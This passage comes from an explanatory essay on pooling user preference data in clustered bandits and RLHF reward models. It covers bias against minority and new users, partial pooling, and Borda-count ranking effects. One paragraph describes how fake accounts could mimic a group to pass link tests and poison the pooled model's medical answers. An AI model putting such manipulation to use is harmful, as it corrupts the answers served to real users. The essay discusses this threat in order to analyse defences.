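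Chains help when users really do fall into distinct types and the links between them are correct. To save computation, Gentile and colleagues started their experiments from a sparse random network, in which most users of the same type had no direct link but could still share data through chains. Chains are risky when some links are wrong or when tastes vary gradually from user to user, as in the example of the three users.

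Pooling only direct neighbours also gives each user her own pool instead of dividing the population into groups. The middle user is in both of the others' pools, but they are not in each other's. Separate pools suit an assistant that answers each user differently, but a developer who wants to train one model per group still has to decide how to divide the users.

### Why a minority pays more

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues prove a limit on how much utility a user can lose because Off-C²PL chose her policy instead of the best one. The limit is simplest under good coverage, which means that everyone's comparisons inform every direction of the preference vector. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

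√(d/c) × (√(1/N) + t√q)

Here d is the number of features, c measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction, N is the number of comparisons in the pool, t is the threshold, and q is the share of those comparisons that come from unlike users. The noise term, √(1/N), falls as the pool grows. The bias term, t√q, does not fall if the added comparisons come from the same mix of users. Raising t increases N but usually also increases q.

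The formula is more useful for seeing how the loss changes than for estimating its size. With 768 features, a common number for text, the factor in front is in the hundreds even with ideal coverage. Because the theory scales utilities so that the loss can never exceed 2, the limit is informative only for enormous pools. But the factor is the same for everyone in a pool, so the formula is useful for comparing its users.

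In a pool of 90 A-users and 10 B-users who have all given the same number of comparisons, a high enough threshold links everybody. The noise term and the threshold are the same for all 100 users, but the share of data from unlike users, q, is 0.1 for an A-user and 0.9 for a B-user. The bias term is therefore three times as large for the B-user, since √q is 0.95 rather than 0.32.

For Off-C²LUB, Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for ratings, which contains the share q itself instead of its square root. The bias term is therefore nine times as large for a B-user as for an A-user. A simple average of ratings gives the same ratio, because the pooled average differs from the A-users' true value by a tenth of the gap between the two groups' true values, and from the B-users' by nine tenths.

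The ratings example from the previous section shows how this can affect people's estimates. Suppose everyone gives ten ratings with a noise variance of 1, and the two types differ by 0.5.

| Arrangement | Expected squared error for an A-user | For a B-user | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One pool of 100 | 0.0035 | 0.204 | 0.024 |
| A pool for each type | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

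Compared with separate estimates, the mixed pool cuts the average error by about three quarters but doubles the error for every B-user. A developer who made only this comparison and looked only at the average would adopt the mixed pool. Correct grouping would reduce the error for both types. A-users would gain little because their error is already small, but B-users' error would fall to a twentieth of its level in the mixed pool.

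### Whether a threshold can be safe

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues prove that the bias term is zero if the threshold is low enough. With high probability, any two users who pass the link test truly differ by less than the threshold. Suppose the two most similar types in the population are 0.4 apart. If the threshold is 0.4 or less, users of different types then can't pass, so every pool contains only people with the same preferences.

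To use this guarantee, a developer has to know the smallest gap between types, which depends on the preferences the system is meant to learn. The gap also depends on the whole population, so adding one type that nearly matches an existing one lowers the threshold that is safe for everybody.

People's tastes may not come in types at all. If 100 people's weights on warnings are spread at random over a scale from 0 to 1, the closest two will differ by about 0.0001 on average. A threshold that low would link almost nobody, because a pair can be linked only if the threshold exceeds the sum of their two radii. With a threshold of zero, Off-C²PL fits a separate model for each user.

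Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues reply that their method does not depend on exact types. If people in a group differ slightly, the method can treat each person as her own type. Her neighbours then count as unlike users, but they still lie within the threshold, so their data reduce noise while adding a limited bias. The researchers advise a fairly small threshold in such cases.

This reply is correct, but it means that zero bias is no longer guaranteed. In a pool of 100 people who all differ a little, 99% of the data used for each person comes from people who differ from her, so √q is 0.995 and the bias term is almost equal to the threshold, however much data is collected. The developer must again weigh bias against noise, and a single fixed threshold can be too strict for someone with ten comparisons and too lax for someone with 10,000. A small threshold is also hard to use when data are scarce,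 since a threshold of 0.1 can link two users with equal amounts of data only if both radii are below 0.05.

Wang and colleagues study models that are slightly wrong because users of the same type can respond to particular items in ways that the shared preference vector does not capture. However much data it collects, their algorithm can then reliably separate two users only if the gap between them exceeds a minimum that grows with the size of these deviations. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can reduce the average loss per recommendation to zero.

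When the smallest gap is unknown, both papers by Liu and his co-authors give two rules for setting each user's threshold from the data. Both rules start with the people who are demonstrably different from the user, meaning their estimates are further from hers than the two radii combined. Suppose there are two such people, at estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.9, and every radius is 0.1. The true gap to the nearer one is then between 0.3 and 0.7. The cautious rule sets the threshold at 0.3, so the algorithm pools her data with that of people whose estimates are within 0.1 of hers. The generous rule sets it at 0.7, which extends the pool to anyone within 0.5. If nobody is demonstrably different from her, the threshold is zero and the algorithm uses only her data.

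Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues recommend the cautious rule where bias is the greater danger, as in health care, education, or RLHF with annotators from different regions. They recommend the generous rule for sparse data from people who are fairly alike. Neither rule restores the guarantee. The generous rule never sets the threshold below the smallest gap between types, so it may let in users who are unlike the user in question. The cautious rule can do so too, because a type that the data cannot yet distinguish from hers does not affect the threshold. In a large population, the cautious rule can also exclude users who are like her, because somebody will often be only just distinguishable from her. For example, if the estimated distance between them is 0.21 and their two radii add up to 0.20, the threshold is 0.01 and she has no neighbours.

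Another difficulty is that the proof requires large radii. Suppose there are 40 people with 1,000 comparisons each and 768 features, scaled as the theory assumes. The formula then gives each person a radius above 1, whatever penalty and confidence level the developer picks. Two radii add up to more than 2, so a pair can pass the link test only if the threshold is above 2. But the theory limits preference vectors to a length of 1, so no two people can differ by more than 2 anyway. A developer could still sort people usefully with such a threshold, or with smaller radii that work well in practice, but the guarantee would no longer exclude anyone.

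The guarantee also assumes that people's comparisons reflect what they want. Someone who wants to change what a group receives could imitate its members. Suppose a seller of supplements opens 50 accounts that share the group's taste in recipes and travel advice but prefer medical answers that recommend supplements. The comparisons about recipes and travel keep the accounts' estimates close to the group's and shrink their radii, so the accounts pass the link test, and the pooled model then counts their answers about medicine like anyone else's. Accounts that stray too far lose their links, but a higher threshold lets them stray further. Research on manipulation has mostly concerned models that everyone shares. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that annotators who understand how a system combines their answers can have reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof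 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reviews possible defences, including methods that tolerate a certain fraction of corrupted comparisons and payments designed to reward honest answers. Clustering can weaken both of these, because 50 accounts are a tiny fraction of a large population but could outnumber a minority of ten, and a seller who profits from the result may not care about the payment.

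### What the experiments found

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested their ratings algorithms on 1,000 users of ten types, using half of each dataset for learning. The table gives the average utility lost per choice in the tests with the most data.

| Method | 200,000 records | 600,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Separate models | 0.145 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
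| Off-CLUB (cuts links) | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Off-C²LUB (adds links, cautious threshold) | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Five times as much data did not improve the single model, because all of its remaining error was bias. Separate models improved steadily but were still far behind. The two clustering methods did equally well, as expected when everyone has given enough data for the types to be clear.

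With 20,000 to 100,000 records, or roughly 10 to 50 per user for learning, the choice between cutting and adding mattered. Off-C²LUB with the generous threshold lost 33% less utility than Off-CLUB on artificial data, 56% less with preference vectors derived from Yelp reviews, and 41% less with vectors derived from MovieLens film ratings.

The same experiments measured how much utility is lost when the right threshold is unknown. With 30,000 records of artificial data, the generous rule lost 1.22 times as much utility as the best fixed threshold, the cautious rule 1.50 times and CLUB 2.55 times. On Yelp the figures were 1.24, 1.41 and 2.26. Choosing a threshold from the data therefore worked reasonably well, and setting it too high was better than setting it too low. But these figures are averages over all users, which can hide losses to a minority.

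Results on real user data are more mixed. Gentile and colleagues tested CLUB on records from Last.fm, a music service where many users listen to the same popular artists, and Delicious, a bookmarking site where users' interests had less in common. CLUB beat both a single model and separate models on Last.fm, but clearly lost to separate models on Delicious. Gentile and colleagues suggest that starting with no links might work better for data like Delicious's.

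For pairwise comparisons, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues first created 40 artificial users of eight types, with users of the same type differing slightly, and gave the algorithms between 100 and 1,000 comparisons from each user. Off-C²PL lost 95.1% less utility than full pooling but only 3.39% less than separate models. Separate models were clearly worse when data were scarce and became competitive once they had more than 80% of the comparisons.

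The second test used people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. It included only annotators who had made more than 1,000 comparisons, and used 1,000 from each. Off-C²PL's loss was 82.8% smaller than full pooling's and 86.2% smaller than that of separate models. Full pooling therefore did slightly better than separate models, the reverse of the result on artificial data. This would make sense if the annotators largely agreed about what makes a good summary. Off-C²PL also beat k-means, a standard clustering method, by 61.5%, and its loss was close to zero with about 400 comparisons per person.

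Nobody knows the best policy for a real annotator, so the researchers fitted an estimate of it by maximum likelihood to the full dataset, including the comparisons the algorithms learned from, and measured every algorithm's loss against that estimate. The near-zero loss therefore shows that Off-C²PL can use part of the data to choose roughly what a model fitted to all of it would choose, but not that the annotators would prefer those choices.

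The paper also does not specify whether the benchmark was one policy for all annotators or a separate one for each. A single policy would hide the disagreements that clustering is supposed to preserve. A more direct test would hold back some of each annotator's comparisons and check how well each method predicts them.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues also varied the threshold and report that both extremes did badly, as the theory predicts. But their explanation appears reversed. They write that "overly small values merge unrelated users" and that overly large ones keep similar users apart, whereas under their own link test a small threshold blocks links and a large one links dissimilar users. This may be only a slip in wording, but it matters somewhat more because they do not report which threshold or radii produced their main results. Without those values, a developer cannot tell whether the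 gains came from a threshold chosen by one of the two data-based rules or from one tuned with knowledge of the answer.

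## What happens to users with little or uneven data

The new user of the chat assistant has made only five comparisons, too few to show whether she resembles or differs from other users. The adding rule therefore uses only her own five comparisons, the cutting rule gives her the crowd's model, and partial pooling moves her model most of the way to the group's average.

She may have to wait a long time for a link. Off-C²LUB, the ratings algorithm that adds links, also doesn't link anyone who has fewer than a minimum number of records. With 100 users, two features, the most even coverage the theory allows and a 5% chance of error, that minimum is about 750 records, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues' formula. A developer could lower the minimum, but would then lose part of the guarantee against linking the wrong people.

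### How partial pooling can reverse a preference

Suppose the new user's comparisons are now about medicines, and the system estimates each person's taste for answers without warnings. The group's average is +1. Her true taste is −1, so she wants the warnings. If she has made n comparisons, the system puts a weight of n/(n + 20) on her own data and the rest on the group's average. The expected estimate of her taste is

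(−1 × n + 1 × 20) / (n + 20) = (20 − n) / (n + 20)

With five comparisons, the expected estimate is +0.6, which has the wrong sign, so the assistant leaves out the warnings she wants. The expected estimate reaches zero only at 20 comparisons.

This weight is the best one on average for the population if people's tastes follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and each comparison measures a taste with a noise variance of 20. Comparisons can be that noisy when the two answers differ only slightly in their warnings. About one person in 44 would then have a taste of −1 or lower. The table shows how often someone with a taste of exactly −1 gets an estimate with the wrong sign.

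| Her comparisons | Weight on her data | Expected estimate | Wrong sign, own data alone | Wrong sign, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | +0.60 | 31% | 93% |
| 10 | 33% | +0.33 | 24% | 76% |
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| 40 | 67% | −0.33 | 8% | 24% |
| 80 | 80% | −0.60 | 2% | 7% |

With five comparisons, partial pooling still lowers her expected squared error, from 4.0 to 2.7. Estimates from her data alone vary so widely that the pooled estimate, which stays fairly close to +0.6, is nearer on average to her true value of −1. A developer who measured squared error would therefore conclude that pooling helped her, even though it raises the chance that the assistant makes the wrong choice for her from 31% to 93%.

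For a typical user with a taste of +1, partial pooling cuts the chance of estimating the wrong sign from 31% to less than 1%. Not pooling new users' data at all would protect the unusual ones but make estimates considerably worse for everyone else. Full pooling with thousands of others would work just as well for the typical user, but it would almost always give the unusual user the wrong sign, even if she provided a few dozen more comparisons.

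### Many comparisons and one untested question

A user can also make hundreds of comparisons and remain poorly observed if those comparisons never test some of their preferences. Suppose two people both prefer short answers, with a weight of −0.6 on length. One has a weight of +0.8 on warnings and the other −0.8. Each compares 500 pairs of answers that differ by one unit in length and not at all in warnings. Both choose the shorter answer with the same probability, so their data can't show that they differ on warnings. A model with a penalty on large weights will set the untested weight to zero for both. Their estimated preference vectors will be nearly identical, although their true vectors are 1.6 apart and the maximum distance is 2.

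The information matrix shows this gap in the data. For each comparison, an algorithm finds how much the two answers differ on each feature and multiplies these differences in pairs, including each with itself. It then adds up the products over all comparisons. For any direction, meaning any mix of the features, the matrix gives the total squared difference between the answers along that direction. The smallest eigenvalue is the total for the direction that the comparisons test least. In the example, the total is 500 for length and 0 for warnings, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0. It would be 10 if ten of the 500 comparisons had tested warnings instead, and 250 if half of them had.

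Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues make each user's confidence radius inversely proportional to the square root of this eigenvalue. With ten comparisons about warnings, the radius is about five times as large as with 250, even though the user has made 500 comparisons in both cases. The ratings algorithms instead calculate the radius from the number of records, which is valid only if the records cover every direction. An algorithm that assumed this here would link the two people with high confidence.

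Counting how often each feature varies does not solve the problem. Suppose answers with more warnings are always longer by the same amount. All 500 comparisons then test both features, but only together. A user with weights of −0.6 on length and +0.8 on warnings makes the same choices as one with +0.8 on length and −0.6 on warnings, because both pairs of weights add up to 0.2. The smallest eigenvalue is again 0, since no comparison tests length against warnings. Adding more users who answer the same questions would not raise it.

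Pooling can fill a gap in one user's comparisons with data from users who have answered the missing question. But if the rule for splitting users into pools leaves someone who wants warnings among people who dislike them, their data may determine her weight on warnings, because her own comparisons never tested it.

### Who ends up poorly observed

A system can drive away the people it serves badly, so users with little data may differ on average from everyone else. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett observe in *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems, A Clustering Solution* that people who can't find what they want are unlikely to keep using a recommender. Those who leave early leave little data, so the system still relies on the group's average when it serves the next person like them. That average would be a sensible starting point if chance alone decided who gave little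 data, because those users would then resemble everyone else on average.

Researchers disagree about how often unusual taste and scarce data go together. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes users outside the mainstream as less active, with less informative records. But Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, found many active users with unusual tastes among people who logged location check-ins or reviewed businesses or books. They split users at the median twice, once by activity and once by the average popularity of the items each user chose. Active users with niche tastes made up 23% to 26% of users and supplied 38% to 45% of the data.

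Heavy users might choose obscure items because they have run out of popular ones. To check this, the researchers shuffled the records at random while keeping each user's activity and each item's popularity fixed. The real data contained significantly more active niche users than the shuffled data. Another 24% to 27% of users had niche tastes but little activity, and supplied only 10% to 13% of the data. The datasets also cannot include people who gave up before leaving a record.

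Active niche users need a model that gives their own data enough weight, while inactive ones may need data from other people. Active users with similar tastes are a promising source. When Liu, Weis and colleagues added different kinds of users to a training set, adding active niche users improved recommendations for niche users by up to 10%. This addition helped niche users the most in two of the three datasets, and users overall the most in all three.

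Some social groups can also receive worse service than others. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites research documenting unequal service by language, gender and age. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) discusses evidence that children and adolescents are a small share of music listeners and have markedly different tastes from other age groups. A model fitted mostly to adults has little information about these younger listeners, and may have even less about those who share an adult's account.

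### What recommender studies have measured

Recommender researchers call people who only partly agree with any group of users "grey sheep". Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett used a clustering algorithm to identify them as users whose similarity to every cluster fell below a threshold. They found 18 among 943 users of the film site MovieLens and 157 among 1,214 users of another, FilmTrust. The average prediction error for these users was 2.2% higher than for all users on MovieLens and 9.1% higher on FilmTrust. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest error for everyone else, so the counts reflect which exclusions reduced that error as much as how many people had unusual tastes.

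Gras, Brun and Boyer found a much larger gap in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?* (2017). They used 20 million MovieLens ratings and a method that describes each user by weights on 20 shared dimensions. The median grey sheep had a typical error of 1.18 stars, compared with 0.78 for the median normal user. At least three quarters of the grey sheep had an error above 1.0, while at least three quarters of normal users had one below 0.96. The researchers had removed everyone with fewer than 20 ratings, so very small profiles do not explain the result.

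But part of this gap follows from how the study defined grey sheep. It identified them by comparing their ratings with the distribution of other people's ratings of the same films, and unusual ratings are bound to be hard to predict from other people's. Someone who rates films carelessly could also be identified as a grey sheep. Gras and colleagues also report that two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a separate model for unusual users helps them. A separate model may not help, because people who differ from the majority do not necessarily resemble one another.

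Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, grouped Last.fm users by how closely their listening matched that of all users, then compared the 1,000 least mainstream, 1,000 near the median and the 1,000 most mainstream. On a scale up to 1,000, the most accurate of four methods had an average error of 38.5 for the least mainstream group, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for the most mainstream. The least and most mainstream groups had both listened to about 500 artists per person, so the small difference between their errors is hard to attribute to the amount of data. The middle group had listened to about 715 artists per person, which the researchers suggest is why its error was lowest.

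Recommendations can also err toward popular items, especially for users who are less interested in them. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) divided 3,000 MovieLens users into three groups by their interest in popular films. A method that borrows ratings from similar users had an average error of 0.80 stars for the least interested group and 0.72 for the most interested. The films it recommended to the least interested group were on average 64% more popular than those they had already rated, compared with 20% for the most interested group. The gap was wider for anime, at 74% and 8%, but reversed for music, where Kowald suspects that the measure fails because it ignores repeated listening.

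Differences can be larger when researchers measure how well recommendations are ranked rather than the error in predicted ratings. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted users into fifths by their average similarity to everyone else. They scored each user's top 20 recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when items the user had chosen appeared nearer the top. They tested a remedy called TALL, which combines several models and gives each one more weight for the users it predicts well. It also adjusts how fast the models learn from each user.

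| Dataset | Least mainstream fifth, standard model | Most mainstream fifth, standard model | Least mainstream fifth, TALL | Most mainstream fifth, TALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.473 |
| Yelp | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.077 | 0.151 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.201 |

TALL helped both groups on all three datasets, but the gap between them narrowed only on MovieLens. Pan and colleagues accept this because they aim to raise the scores of the worst-served users without lowering anyone else's. Their similarity measure divides the number of items two people have both chosen by the number that either has chosen, so it tends to be low for someone with few records. The least mainstream fifth may therefore include people with ordinary tastes but little data, as well as people with unusual tastes.

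The study also identifies training length as a cause, separate from the choice of which users to pool. In one test, accuracy for the most mainstream users peaked after about 60 passes through the training data, while the least mainstream needed nearly 300. A developer who stops training when average accuracy is highest may stop before the model has learned what unusual users want.

Unusual users might also do better if they could choose a different recommender. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (Buhayh, 2025) describes simulations of a market with one general recommender and one niche recommender. Users with niche tastes got better results than with a single recommender for everyone. This remedy depends on users knowing that the general recommender serves them badly, which a new user may not know.

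### The people left out of the tests

The 76 annotators in the Reddit data had judged from 2 to more than 18,000 pairs of summaries each. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues tested only the 42 who had judged more than 1,000 pairs, which excluded 45% of the annotators. The experiment therefore could not measure whether other people's data would have helped or misrepresented someone who had judged only two pairs.

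Even in the tests with scarce data, the algorithm received 100 comparisons from every person. So no test included a user with few comparisons among users with many, whose data can outweigh that user's.

Such exclusions have a practical reason. A researcher needs held-back judgments to check a prediction, and two judgments leave almost nothing to hold back. But a researcher could take an annotator with 5,000 judgments, hide all but five from the algorithm, and use the hidden ones to check its predictions. Hiding judgments on one subject would test the effect of uneven coverage. Neither test would show whether people who stop after two judgments differ from those who make thousands.

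### Asking the right questions

A system that lacks data on a user can ask her for more. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues propose A²-Off-C²PL, which starts from the links and pooled data that Off-C²PL produces and then chooses more comparisons for one user. At each step it picks the pair of answers that differ most in the directions the existing data cover poorly.

Suppose the data consist of 490 comparisons about length and ten about warnings. For a pair that differs by one unit in a single feature, the rule's squared score is one divided by the existing total for that feature. A warnings pair scores 1/10 and a length pair 1/490, so the algorithm chooses a question about warnings. Ten such questions raise the smallest eigenvalue from 10 to 20, whereas ten split evenly between the two features would raise it to 15. With 768 features and one neglected direction, a targeted question can replace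 up to 768 questions spread evenly over all the features.

That gain depends on having pairs of answers that differ in the neglected direction and little else, and it shrinks when many directions are neglected. Five comparisons can provide information about at most five of 768 directions, and even perfectly chosen questions would have to cover the other 763 before the smallest eigenvalue rose by one. Targeted questions therefore help someone with uneven data more than someone with hardly any, unless the system first reduces the number of weights it has to learn.

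The algorithm measures coverage over the whole pool. If a user's neighbours have made thousands of comparisons about warnings, it will not ask her about them, even if she is the only person in the pool who disagrees. The strict link test reduces this danger, because a user whose data leave a direction untested will usually have no neighbours. But she then has to answer the questions without help from other people's data. The algorithm does not repeat the link test after she answers, although her new comparisons might be enough to find people like her.

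In the experiments, the algorithm started with 20% of the data and then used answers to 500 questions. On the Reddit data, its loss of utility was 57.5% smaller than with randomly chosen questions and 87.6% smaller than with well-chosen questions but no past data. On artificial data, the reductions were 18.0% and 58.7%. Well-chosen questions clearly helped, but few users of an assistant would answer 500.

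### Acting when the data are inconclusive

A system can also allow for its uncertainty when it acts. In the earlier example, suppose the user's five comparisons average −1, which matches her true taste. The partial-pooling estimate is +0.6, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.4. Given this estimate and its uncertainty, there is a 25% chance that she wants the warnings, up from 16% before she made any comparisons.

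An assistant that acts on the estimate alone will leave the warnings out. If it also weighs how bad each mistake would be, it should include them whenever omitting a wanted warning is more than three times as bad as including an unwanted one. That is plausible for medicines. For recipes, an answer that is too long is about as bad as one that is too short, so the assistant may as well go with what most users prefer. When a mistake would be serious and the user is available, the assistant can ask her whether she wants the warnings.

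The 25% is correct only if she was drawn at random from the population the system learned from. If people with unusual tastes tend to leave early, a user with five comparisons is more likely to be unusual than the figure implies. A developer who estimated the spread of tastes from heavy users alone would have no way to notice this.

### Learning a person from a few examples

Personal reward models can also make use of a few comparisons. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one network to turn a person's comparisons into a short numerical summary and another to predict rewards from that summary. The trained networks can process a new user's comparisons immediately, so she doesn't need a separate model. But the networks learn from other users what a few choices usually imply, so they can predict the wrong rewards for a person whose choices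 imply something else.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared this method with seven others and reported results for atypical and new users separately. For the atypical user, they used a dataset in which eight existing reward models stand in for people. One of the eight agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time, and the shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences. A separate model fitted to the user's own data preserved them. A method that combines shared and personal learning preserved them only partly, even though it had the best average accuracy across users of all the methods.

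The researchers supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons for new users. Applying the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using the shared model. This is a crude form of pooling, and with so few existing users there may have been no close match. Group preference optimization, which trains a network on many users' data to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, worked best. It came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. However, on another artificial dataset, where users disagreed about almost everything, it failed to learn individual preferences even with more data.

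In Dong and colleagues' overall comparison, variational preference learning and group preference optimization could adapt to new users but did not protect minority users. Separate models for each person protected minority users but needed plenty of data from each. A new user with unusual tastes needs both adaptation and protection, and no method did well at both. The evidence from real people came only from the five most active Reddit annotators, each of whom agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time.

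*P-GenRM* (2026) gives more encouraging figures for small groups. It tests a personal reward model on PRISM, the dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers, with users sorted into groups of 18 to 930 samples each. The model predicted 65.3% of choices correctly overall and 65.2% when every group counted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% between groups, but if those sample counts refer to test data, chance alone could produce much of that spread. The method's own clustering forms the groups, so if it put someone in the wrong group, that group's average would hide the model's errors in predicting her choices.

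Other tests measure how well a method adapts to new people but don't report results separately for those with unusual tastes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapted a model to 500 users held out of training and found lower accuracy when it had very few examples from each. The researchers drew these users from the same distribution as the original raters and warn that real users may differ. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recruited 960 people online to test a method that asks each user a few questions before choosing an answer. Half of them played an assigned persona instead of expressing their own tastes. Results from the other half could have shown how well the method works for unusual users if the researchers had measured how far each person's tastes differed from everyone else's and compared the most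 unusual participants with the rest.

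## What a single model learns from people who disagree

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons in one reward model, so it doesn't distinguish unusual users from typical ones. When users disagree, the model learns to rank answers by how often each one wins. This ranking can favour an answer with lower average utility than another, even if the developer hoped the model would learn average utility.

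### Why one set of rewards cannot fit everyone

Suppose an assistant can answer a question about a medicine with no warnings, one warning or a full list. Half of the annotators value these answers at 0, 3 and 6. The other half don't care about warnings, so they choose at random. Every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The first half of the annotators prefer one warning to none 95% of the time and the second half 50% of the time, so one warning wins about 73% of these comparisons. The full list beats one warning equally often. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds for the two steps, each about 2.65 to 1, to get 7 to 1, so it predicts that the full list will beat no warnings 88% of the time. The full list actually wins only 75% of the time, because half of the annotators still choose at random however many warnings there are.

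No three rewards can reproduce 73%, 73% and 75%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.7 apart, less than half the true average gap of 1.5. They predict 67%, 67% and 81%. More data would not help, because the observed percentages contain no random error.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers need not be a Bradley–Terry chooser. Their proof uses the fact that, for a single Bradley–Terry chooser, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance of the reverse cycle. In the warnings example, the two chances are 13% and 6%.

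The fitted model at least ranks the three answers correctly here. But no rewards fit the data, so the result depends on which errors the fitting method allows.

### A ranking by comparisons won

Reward models are usually fit by maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it has in the data, raising the answer's reward improves the fit, and lowering it helps if the model predicts too many. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total of wins therefore equals its observed total, even if the predictions for particular pairs are wrong.

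An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn at random from the dataset. At the best fit, then,

average predicted chance that y beats a random alternative = Borda count of y

The left side increases with the reward of y, and every answer is compared with the same mix of alternatives. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward, so the model ranks answers by Borda count.

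Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell published this result in 2023. Shirali and colleagues adapt it to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer its own reward, and pairs of answers drawn independently from the same set.

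Ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by utility when everyone has the same preferences. When people differ, the two rankings can diverge, because a person's choice counts as at most one win, however strongly she feels.

### How a strong objection gets lost

In one example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive.

| | Inoffensive answer | Offensive answer |
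|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility for the 10% | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average utility | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Share of comparisons won | 44% | 56% |

The offensive answer has an average utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so maximizing average utility would mean rejecting it. Each person in the majority values it 0.5 more than the inoffensive answer and so picks it 62% of the time. The minority almost never pick it, so it wins 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 0% = 56% of comparisons. The fitted model therefore gives it a reward about 0.24 higher than the inoffensive answer's, although its average utility is 0.6 lower.

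Making the answer more offensive to the minority changes almost nothing. If they valued it at −1,000, it would still win 56%, because they already reject it nearly every time. If they were indifferent between the two answers, it would win 61%. However strong their objection is, it can lower the answer's share by at most five percentage points.

The size of the minority matters much more. With the utilities in the table, the offensive answer has lower average utility than the alternative once more than 4.5% of people find it offensive. A model trained on the comparisons ranks it lower only once that share passes about 20%. Between those two shares, the model prefers the offensive answer even though its average utility is lower.

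*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the same effect through weights. It assumes that the differences between answers' features follow a bell curve, which makes the fitted preference vector proportional to a weighted average of people's vectors. Each person's weight is the average variance of her choices. Someone who picks either answer half the time has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so the second person's vector gets a much smaller weight.

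The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that a person's weight shrinks in proportion as her preferences grow stronger, so her influence levels off. This is milder than their conclusion that the model ignores the people who care most. If each feature difference has a variance of 1, a person with a preference vector of length 10 has about 3.3 times as much influence as a person with one of length 0.5, although her preferences are 20 times as strong.

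Their remedy is to train the model to predict which answer wins each pair, not how often it wins. This works if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that anyone who likes an answer more than average is balanced by someone who likes it equally less. The answer the majority prefers then also has the higher average utility. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real users, the remedy cut the share of pairs that the model ranked differently from average utility from 12% to 8%. It would not help with the offensive answer, because a few people lose a lot and nobody gains nearly as much.

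### How a compromise can win without being popular

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size compare summaries. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
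| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Against short summaries, they win 73% of the time with groups A and C and 5% of the time with group B, which averages to 50.3%. Against long summaries, the average is the same, with groups A and B swapped. Short and long summaries tie with each other. Groups A and B each gain three units from getting their favourite instead of the medium summary, but their favourite beats medium only somewhat more often (95%) than medium beats their least favourite (73%), which they prefer it to only weakly.

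*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later training can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model. Here the margin is 0.3 percentage points, and the fitted reward for medium length is only 0.013 above the others. RLHF multiplies the odds of one answer against another by the exponential of a fraction, the gap between their rewards over the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If that strength is 0.01, the odds of a medium summary against either alternative rise to about 3.6 to 1. A policy that started with equal shares would then give medium summaries 64% of the time, whereas it would almost never give them if the rewards were the true averages.

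### Why the choice of alternatives matters

An answer's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with, so a developer can change the ranking by changing which answers annotators compare, even if nobody's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size and three answers.

| Answer | Utility for group A | Utility for group B | Average utility | Wins against the third answer |
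|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57% |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 52% |
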